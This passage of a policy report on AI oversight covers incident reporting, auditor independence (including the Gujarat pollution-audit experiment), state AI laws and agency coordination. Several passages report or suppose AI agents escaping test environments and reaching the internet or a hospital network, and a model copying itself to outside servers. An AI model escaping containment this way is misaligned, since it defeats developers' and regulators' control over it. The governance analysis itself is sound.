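| SAFE | For members | SAFE, affected organisations and sometimes the public | Some | Draft, with no announced launch |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | No | Member developers | Vulnerabilities and threats | Operating, according to the Forum |
| OpenAI's framework | Under company policy only | The public | Yes, if OpenAI chooses | Operating since September |
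| White House process | The task force says so, without stated penalties | Federal officials and those affected | Not settled | Still in design, as far as the public knows |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | CAISSI, the NSA and sometimes the public | Yes | Published, with no public figures on use |

Outside the state and EU laws, the existing arrangements are voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

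### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI wants some of these decisions to be set by law. The table lists GovAI's seven recommendations, each with the objection a developer or an official would be most likely to raise.

| Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | Officials may receive more reports than they can read |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Reports may reveal unreleased products |
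| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Few outsiders have the skills, and they would need access to dangerous models |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Anyone running an open-weight model could remove the identifier |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Storage is expensive and logs may contain users' private information |
| Try out a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for early and candid reports | Companies may escape the consequences of carelessness |
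| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Details could help attackers |

Independent investigation would make the most difference. Even the EU, which received a report on the Hugging Face attack, does not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Investigators are scarce, which is a reason to limit investigations to a few serious events each year. A three-person team from METR and Redwood did useful work in six days at OpenAI's offices, but a legal right of access would have let them choose their own questions.

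A safe harbour is harder to defend, because victims may reasonably ask why a company should benefit from confessing. In a compromise based on the FAA's waiver, a regulator could waive its fine for a company that reported promptly, but still record the violation, require repairs and leave victims free to sue. The waiver would not cover deliberate or concealed conduct.

The FAA's five-year condition would work badly for AI companies, though. OpenAI's agents were involved in several incidents within a few months, so a finding on the first would have removed the company's protection for the others and much of its reason to report them. A better condition might be that the company has fixed the fault behind its previous report.

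### Agreeing on responses before a crisis

Even when a report arrives on time, each recipient may wait for another to act. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry is meant to reveal this problem in advance. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be public, with the plans restricted to the bodies concerned.

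Suppose organizations file plans for a scenario in which an AI agent escapes during a hacking test and enters a hospital's network. The evaluator plans to stop the test once the developer agrees, and the developer plans to agree once the evaluator has confirmed the escape. The hospital plans to call the national cyber agency, which plans to email the developer. Each plan sounds responsible, but together they leave the agent running while the evaluator and developer wait for each other. An official who compared the plans could spot the problem in an afternoon and ask the evaluator to change its plan so that it can stop the test without the developer's permission.

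The main objection is that companies may file impressive plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha recognises this risk, and the risk that filed plans could give everyone false confidence. The proposal would reward good plans with benefits such as access to public computing resources, but these would also attract plans that are merely well written. The bonds matter more, since pledges alone did not preserve cooperation in the threshold experiments. But before a company forfeits its bond, someone has to establish that its declared trigger was met, which is difficult when only the company has the logs.

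Mengesha answers that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. This is persuasive for cases like the hospital, where everybody wants the agent stopped and the only problem is that their plans don't fit together, but much less so where a company would have to give up a product launch to act. Exercises would expose some empty promises, especially if the organisers called the phone number in each plan at night without warning.

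## Auditors: who chooses them, who pays them and whom they must tell

Incident reports and response plans contain only what a company chooses to include. An auditor can check whether that information is true, but this helps outsiders only if the auditor is willing to investigate thoroughly and free to tell them what it finds. Both conditions depend on who selects the auditor, who pays it and whom it must tell. When the developer is the client, the auditor may lack that willingness or freedom.

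The choice of auditor can go wrong even if every auditor is honest. A developer worried about its AI agents could hire a firm that specialises in reviewing written policies, and get an accurate report that doesn't cover the agents. If some auditors are lenient, developers can seek them out, so a reputation for leniency brings in business.

An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to keep that developer happy. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would cost the auditor $400,000 on average in the next year alone. Paying the auditor the same fee whatever the report says does not remove this incentive, because the auditor could still lose next year's contract.

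Confidentiality clauses can silence auditors as they do evaluators. An auditor that resigns in protest may not be free to tell its successor why.

Making an auditor independent of a developer in one way does not make it independent in others. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI still had to agree to the questions and could remove non-public information from the report.

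### The Gujarat experiment

Economists ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when the company under audit no longer chooses or pays the auditor (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, certain plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire a private firm every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely read them, even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were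 probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
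4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of these plants to compare the two systems.

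Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have been inventing passing readings that would look plausible.

| Outcome, all pollutants | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
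|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Pollution about six months after the last audits, in standard deviations | (baseline) | 0.21 lower |
| Readings truly within the limit at that time | 57% | 60%, a difference that could be chance |

The reform's effect on honesty is large and well established. Some firms audited plants inside and outside the reform in the same season, and they reported more pollution at the plants where it applied. So the reform did not just attract more honest firms. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to report it.

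The evidence that pollution fell is weaker. The margin of error covers falls from about 0.02 to about 0.4 standard deviations, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of plants within the limit hardly changed. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

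Because the researchers introduced the changes together, it is unclear how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

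### What carries over to AI

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), that would be 1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

Assigning auditors is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations could audit a frontier developer. Some of them already work for developers as evaluators, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest might leave nobody. Random assignment may not be essential, because a public body could choose the auditor, as long as the developer could not refuse or dismiss its choice. A lottery mainly adds protection against favouritism by that body. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer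 than a year where a client takes time to understand, as a frontier developer does. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reputation to lose, but they think recent American experience shows that concern for reputation is not enough without regulation.

Back-checks would need a different design because there would be few audits. If six developers each had one audit a year, and each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, there would be a 26% chance that none of the year's audits was back-checked. It would be better to repeat a small part of every audit, such as a sample of the model tests or an attempt to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. The back-checkers could also secretly switch off a monitor in a copy of the developer's system to see whether the auditor noticed. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which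 whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and rewards the inspector for reporting it.

Choosing what to measure is a deeper problem. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two competent AI auditors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate without either being careless or dishonest. Paying for accuracy would then reward an auditor for agreeing with whoever rechecks the work, and if both used the same flawed test, both would be paid well for missing the same fault. Pay should probably depend on accuracy only for facts, such as whether a test took place, who approved an exception and which logs exist.

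Even honest reports would not necessarily change what developers do. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the readings would go to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Better audits of AI developers might mainly make reports more accurate unless those reports go to a body that can impose comparable consequences.

### When financial auditors must go to the regulator

Financial auditors usually work for the companies they check, and the law generally requires them to keep clients' secrets. Legislators have nevertheless defined cases in which the auditor must tell a regulator. In the United States, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, works in steps:

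1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred, tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management fails to deal with it, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
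4. If the auditor does not get that copy, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it wrote in such a report.

European rules go further in some respects. Under a 2014 EU regulation, auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies must promptly tell the supervisor about material breaches of the rules that govern the business, serious threats to its survival, or their own refusal to approve its accounts. An auditor that does this in good faith does not break its duty of confidentiality. Britain introduced a similar duty for banks' auditors in 1994, after the bank BCCI collapsed. Until then, auditors had been allowed to report to the regulator but did not have to.

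American auditors rarely reach the last step. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, counted only about 30 reports under Section 10A in more than seven years. Auditors may be avoiding the duty, or companies may give in before the auditor has to report. The count fits either explanation. The duty also doesn't help when an auditor hasn't noticed the problem, as with EY before it found out that Wirecard's money was missing.

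A version for AI would need equally definite triggers. If an auditor found that one employee acting alone could copy a model's weights, it would tell management and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company missed the deadline, the auditor would tell the board, and the company would have one business day to inform the regulator before the auditor did so. This would make the next year's auditor much less likely to find the same weakness. Other triggers could be concealing a reportable incident or refusing to give the auditor essential records. "Any serious safety concern" would be a poor trigger, because an auditor that wanted to keep its client could nearly always decide that a concern wasn't serious enough.

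Most of the United States has no AI regulator for auditors to report to, so legislators would have to name a recipient as well as create the duty to report.

### Who selects, who pays and who learns the result

Current proposals and laws give more attention to auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest than to who hires them.

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who receives the result |
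|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | Not fixed; standard terms should stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors | Not fixed; the proposal calls for alternatives to payment by the developer | Model internals, training, security, records and staff, depending on the level | Board and executives in full, regulators in some cases, others in summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
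| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an assessment, from a list of state-designated organisations | The company may pay | Whatever the company agrees to | The state gets the organisation's methods and funding, not its findings |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | Normally the client | Depends on the audit | The company under audit |
| White House accord | The developer | Normally the developer | Whether controls and monitoring work | A committee of the developer's board |
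| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Work in progress inside the company | Depends on the agreement |

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most ambitious about access. They define four assurance levels, recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier developers, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and judges the company as a whole instead of one system. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so a company could mislead its auditor and still be approved at any of the lower three.

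They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would correct a weakness of annual audits. If a developer replaced its monitoring system in March, the auditor's January conclusion about the old one would lapse, and customers could no longer rely on it.

In July 2026, Illinois had the only American AI law that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires them. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above California's computing threshold to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes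 that this gives auditors roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise they need.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer may hire the same auditor every year. Even Gujarat's old system, which produced so many false readings, limited this to three years. The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois, because an AI auditor must sign a public report and explain its methods, and a large developer is less likely to pay so little that the auditor cannot afford to do the work. But an auditor that wants to be rehired still has an incentive to please the developer.

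The Act also limits what the audit can reveal. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks and transparency. Because the developer writes its own framework, it could pass by faithfully following a weak one. The audit does not directly cover the state's duty to receive incident reports, which is in a separate section.

The auditor gives its report to the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask to see the report also get it with redactions. The developer has to justify the redactions, but officials who cannot read the redacted passages will find the justification hard to judge. The audit rules don't require the auditor to contact the state, even if it finds something urgent.

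Legislators could fix this with a small amendment requiring the auditor to send the full report directly to the agency. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the main legal protection for the developer's secrets is in place. The agency would need staff who could understand the report and keep it secure.

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for removing them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That is fair for the designation system, but Illinois had already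 enacted compulsory audits. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company sued over harm can cite an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives companies some reason to commission audits but less reason to commission strict ones.

AB 1405, which became law the same day, will prohibit unregistered auditors from selling certain AI audits starting in 2029 and let people report auditors' misconduct. The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law includes only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

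A case from accounting shows the risk of weak rules on changing jobs. The firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects auditors' work, and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Back-checks are of little use if the auditor knows which audits will be checked. An auditor hoping for a job with a client has a similar reason to help that client.

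Under the White House accord, the outside auditor reports only to a committee of the developer's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". A board committee can be a useful recipient because it can order repairs, which most regulators in the table cannot. But its members owe their duties to the company, and the accord gives outsiders no way to know whether they acted on the auditor's findings.

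Embedded evaluators could see more than visiting auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in May and June could have noticed that agents kept reaching the internet while there was still time to stop them. METR and Redwood's three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring suggests how much reviewers can find with access to internal code and staff.

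Embedded evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, however, the same auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, while an embedded evaluator might share an office with the developer's staff for months. American nuclear inspectors also work on site, but the regulator employs them, receives their findings and normally moves them after at most seven years. A developer's pledge to admit evaluators does not guarantee any of these safeguards, so the agreement with the evaluators would have to. Its most important terms would be whether the developer can end the arrangement early and whether the evaluator may warn a regulator without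 asking first.

### Private auditors or public testers

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and staff or adapt quickly enough. The halt to CAISSI's publications is another reason to use private auditors, since several would be harder to silence at once. Private auditors can also examine how a company makes decisions, whereas CAISSI tests models. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market, though this does not make the argument wrong.

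To keep standards high, the proposal would add an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft described by DLA Piper, would have the government license and oversee verification organisations, but developers would still hire them. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, but the threat of losing the certificate had little effect while nobody checked their readings. A supervisor that regularly inspected audits would probably do better, as long as the auditors did not know in advance which ones it would inspect.

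Public testers have no clients to please, and they can use classified information about attackers and compare developers with one another. Irregular could compare its four clients but had commercial reasons not to do so in public. Public testers may face political pressure, however, as the worries about CAISI's move towards the White House illustrate.

The two can also be combined in a way that needs fewer public staff. Private auditors would do most of the auditing. A public body would assign them, pay them from developers' fees and receive their full reports. A government testing institute would then repeat part of each audit without warning, redoing about a fifth of the tests if it followed the rate used in Gujarat. Developers would rightly object that this gives one more organisation access to their secrets, so the institute should do its checks on the developer's premises where possible.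 The arrangement also works only if the public body is willing to act on a bad report, and changing who pays the auditor cannot ensure that.

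## One authority, a lead body or a council

A new public authority could assign auditors and act on their reports, or several existing agencies could share the job. Sharing is normal in the United States. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and most joint policymaking by agencies is voluntary. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, counts fifteen federal agencies with a role in food safety. Biber (2012), a law professor at Berkeley, thinks there will always be questions about how much to combine or divide such decisions.

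### Four arrangements

- A *single authority* has both the duty and the power to deal with the whole subject, and no other body has either.
- A *lead body* works alongside others that keep their own powers, but it can give them tasks, demand their information and decide who acts when they disagree.
- A *council of equals* brings together the heads of separate bodies, who decide jointly by vote or consensus. No member can give another an order.
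- *Separate bodies bound by agreements* each decide alone, but have promised in writing to do certain things for one another, such as passing on test results.

Real institutions are better classified by how they settle disagreements than by their names. When two officials in a single authority disagree about whether to stop a model, their common boss decides. If there is a lead body, it decides for the others. A council votes, which may not happen for weeks. Under agreements, each official does what they think is right unless the agreement covers the case.

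| Arrangement | Failures it mainly addresses | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Single authority | Mandate gaps, misplaced reliance, broken feedback loops | Common-cause failure, because one wrong method or one political order affects every check |
| Lead body | Mandate gaps, information silos, misplaced reliance | A broken feedback loop if the lead body is slow and the others wait for it |
| Council of equals | Information silos, and common-cause failures if members compare methods | A broken feedback loop, because each member can blame the others for a decision nobody made |
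| Separate bodies with agreements | Information silos and misplaced reliance, in cases the agreement foresaw | Mandate gaps in cases it did not foresee |

Merging organisations does not make their staff talk to each other, so information silos are not in the single authority's row. The FAA alone certified the 737 MAX in the United States, but its flight-test staff knew things about MCAS that its certification engineers did not.

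*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012), argues that merging agencies will not solve the problems of shared responsibility, partly because a merger creates new boundaries. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 American agencies in 2003, but the FBI and CIA stayed outside it, so the department still depended on others for much of its intelligence about terrorists. Their related report, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), adds that divided responsibility is only sometimes a problem.

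They recommend three kinds of tool. Lawmakers can require one agency to consult another, and may also require it to respond to the other's advice or get its consent. Agencies can sign formal agreements about who does what. They can also make policy jointly, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the road-safety agency did in 2010, when they issued matching rules on cars' emissions and fuel economy so that carmakers could satisfy both with the same cars.

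For AI, a duty to answer testers' findings would probably achieve the most for the least effort. The Commerce Department, for example, could be required to state within 30 days why it accepted or rejected each finding of its testing institute. Officials could still overrule the testers, but there would be a record if they ignored a finding.

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with a lack of coordination. Two bodies can work closely together or not communicate at all, whether or not their jobs overlap. If a government merges two agencies because they don't communicate, it loses the check that a second agency provides, when requiring them to share records might have been enough.

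### Arguments about centralising

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weigh six considerations about whether the world needs one international organisation for AI. Their evidence comes mostly from treaties, which states can refuse to join. A company cannot refuse to be bound by national law in the same way, so some of the paper's arguments apply to national oversight better than others.

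The argument from political power for a central body is that bodies that share a subject sometimes adopt conflicting rules, that nobody can make them stop if they have no common superior, and that a strong central body could. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons even though these are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an example of a strong central body. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

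The WTO example can also support the opposite conclusion, because a strong body crowded out goals that were not its own. An AI authority that cared mostly about economic growth could crowd out safety in the same way. Cihon and colleagues also concede that organisations like the WTO may owe their power to American support. If so, copying their structure would not give an AI authority the same power.

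The efficiency argument for a single authority is that separate bodies duplicate each other's work, that machine learning experts are scarce, and that poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to take part in all of them. Within one country, attending meetings is less of a problem, but the shortage of experts matters just as much. Britain would struggle to give each of the 19 regulators it asked for AI plans its own team of frontier-model specialists, but it could let them borrow specialists from a shared pool without merging the regulators.

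One argument against centralising is that agreement among many countries can take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a tariff cut, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. AI would change a great deal in that time. The argument is weaker for national oversight, since a parliament needs only a majority to act.

Central bodies may also be brittle. They give lobbyists a single target, they are hard to reform, and when one fails, everything that depended on it suffers. A decentralised system would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once. That is unlikely if the parts are fairly independent, but evaluators that share methods and staff may not be. Cihon and colleagues also point out that powerful interests can send people to every forum while small groups cannot, so having many bodies could make capture easier. They suggest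 expiry dates and scheduled renegotiation to keep central bodies from becoming rigid.

Their last argument against centralising is that strict rules keep powerful states out, while rules those states will accept achieve little. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Voluntary schemes face the same dilemma, which national laws mostly avoid. Six large companies joined the White House accord, probably in part because it contains no penalties.

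The other two considerations could favour either side. States can move an issue to a weak forum to avoid strict rules, but campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines also changed forums, and they got a treaty banning the mines. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a body above them, as trade agreements did before they came together in the WTO, although this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it would block better attempts. They recommend watching, for now, whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. The incidents of 2026 suggest that gaps are not being filled, since the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold and arguably outside the EU's statute. That strengthens the case for giving somebody clear responsibility, but it does not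 settle how many other bodies should remain.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after a crisis in which no American regulator had been responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members run financial regulators. It can collect information and recommend that a regulator change its rules. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's, it can also place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

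The Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. GE Capital then shed more than half of its assets, and the Council released it in 2016. This is some evidence that designation works, though GE also had business reasons to shrink. MetLife sued and won, because a judge found that the Council had ignored the cost to the company and departed from its own guidance. The Council had released AIG and Prudential by the end of 2018 and has designated no other company since.

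Its recommendations have had a mixed record as well. In 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not win a majority of her own commission for tighter rules on money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts. The Council then proposed recommendations of its own, which helped get the commission to adopt reforms in 2014, but the Council could not decide what those reforms would be. In March 2020 investors again rushed to withdraw money from some of these funds, and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

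Regular meetings probably also help the regulators notice shared risks, but nobody can count the crises this has prevented. Politics affects the Council too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the Council tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this.

### A macroprudential system for AI

*Macroprudential* regulators look for risks that build up across many institutions, which they could miss by examining each one alone. Mehta wants to apply this approach to the AI models that developers use internally, where product laws are weakest.

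Half of the proposal is a reporting system. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send findings to a government coordinator, which would pass each one to one of four working groups: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would already have a plan for its first steps, such as isolating a network. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, would handle the technical side. Neither has the legal power to demand reports, so Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

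The coordinator would be a lead body that looks for patterns no single developer can see. For instance, two developers might have their safeguards bypassed in the same way in the same month, or several might rely on the same evaluation tools. A coordinator that kept a list of shared tools would have known, before the break-ins, that four developers depended on Irregular.

The other half sets safety requirements that rise with risk, as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. It uses three scores. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

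ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, A is how autonomous the model is, and R is how many systems and users it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. For example, a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.05, would score 4 × 10²⁴. If staff connected it to many more systems and R rose to 0.5, the score would rise tenfold.

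*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to testers who are less independent or have less access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by an independent evaluator who can only send the model prompts count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to its internals count as 300. The third score, *Alignment Robustness*, measures how consistently a model stays within its rules under pressure. A model with high potential for damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would need more isolation and more audits. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced unusually fast.

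The Hugging Face attack shows a problem with the first score. OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, so an honest estimate of R the day before the agents escaped would have been close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum R for highly capable models, but this helps only if the minimum is high enough to account for the chance that isolation fails.

Mehta lists seven ways the system could go wrong.

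| Failure mode | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|
| Companies capture the coordinator | Waiting periods before officials join developers; disclosure of private meetings |
| The state abuses the coordinator, for example to punish a developer or demand secret access | Legal limits on using the data; court review; expiry unless lawmakers renew it |
| Only large developers can afford to comply | Lighter requirements for smaller ones |
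| Some countries stay out | Shared minimum standards; export controls against free-riders |
| Rules slow useful research or push it underground | Covering only frontier projects and major computing providers |
| Developers race towards a threshold or hide their progress | Gradual requirements based on past measurements |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables; audits; publication of the developer's score beside the standard one |

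Mehta admits that the comparison with banking has limits. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet, its creditors charge more when they think it is in trouble, and a central bank can lend to it in a crisis. Nothing equivalent exists for an AI developer. The scores are untested estimates, and Mehta acknowledges the objection that they could provide false assurance. The reporting system doesn't depend on the scores, so a government could reasonably start with reporting and decide about the scores later.

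### The EU, Britain and the United States in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Closest arrangement | Who decides when bodies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Single authority for general-purpose models; separate national authorities for most other AI systems | The AI Office on models; each national authority on the systems it supervises |
| UK | Separate regulators with a voluntary forum | Nobody, unless ministers or parliament step in |
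| US | A White House task force beside independent state laws | The president, within most of the executive branch; the courts, between federal and state law |

The EU has moved furthest towards centralising. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, gave the AI Office more of the supervision of products that developers build on their own models. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so national authorities will have less to enforce until then. A board of member states' representatives helps these authorities apply the rules consistently but does not run their investigations.

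Two nearly identical coding agents can have different supervisors if the model's developer built one and another company built the other. The AI Act addresses part of this problem. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. But this procedure would often not apply to coding agents, because many would not count as high-risk.

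Britain relies on sector regulators. Four of them (for competition, communications, data protection and finance) belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary body founded in 2020. The forum has run a joint advice service for companies with questions that concern more than one regulator, which is a sensible way to prevent contradictory answers. But it has no power over its members, and most of the 19 regulators that ministers asked for AI plans do not belong to it. If a model escaped from a test without harming any company's customers, the incident might not clearly be any regulator's responsibility.

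In September, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes proposes an AI Authority, whose tasks would include aligning the approaches of existing regulators and looking for gaps between their responsibilities. That is closer to a lead body, and probably a better fit for Britain, where regulators already know their own sectors.

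In the United States, the White House task force under Jay Clayton is closest to a lead body, because the president can tell most executive agencies to follow it. But a later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it, and the task force cannot enforce the accord with the six companies because it is voluntary.

Congress could provide a firmer basis. A June discussion draft would have put CAISI in charge of oversight and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the organisations that verify developers' practices, according to a summary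 from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

If the same department received the reports and had the power to act on them, there would be fewer steps between a finding and a decision. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, without mentioning California's condition that someone be injured or killed. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

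On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text was still to come, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

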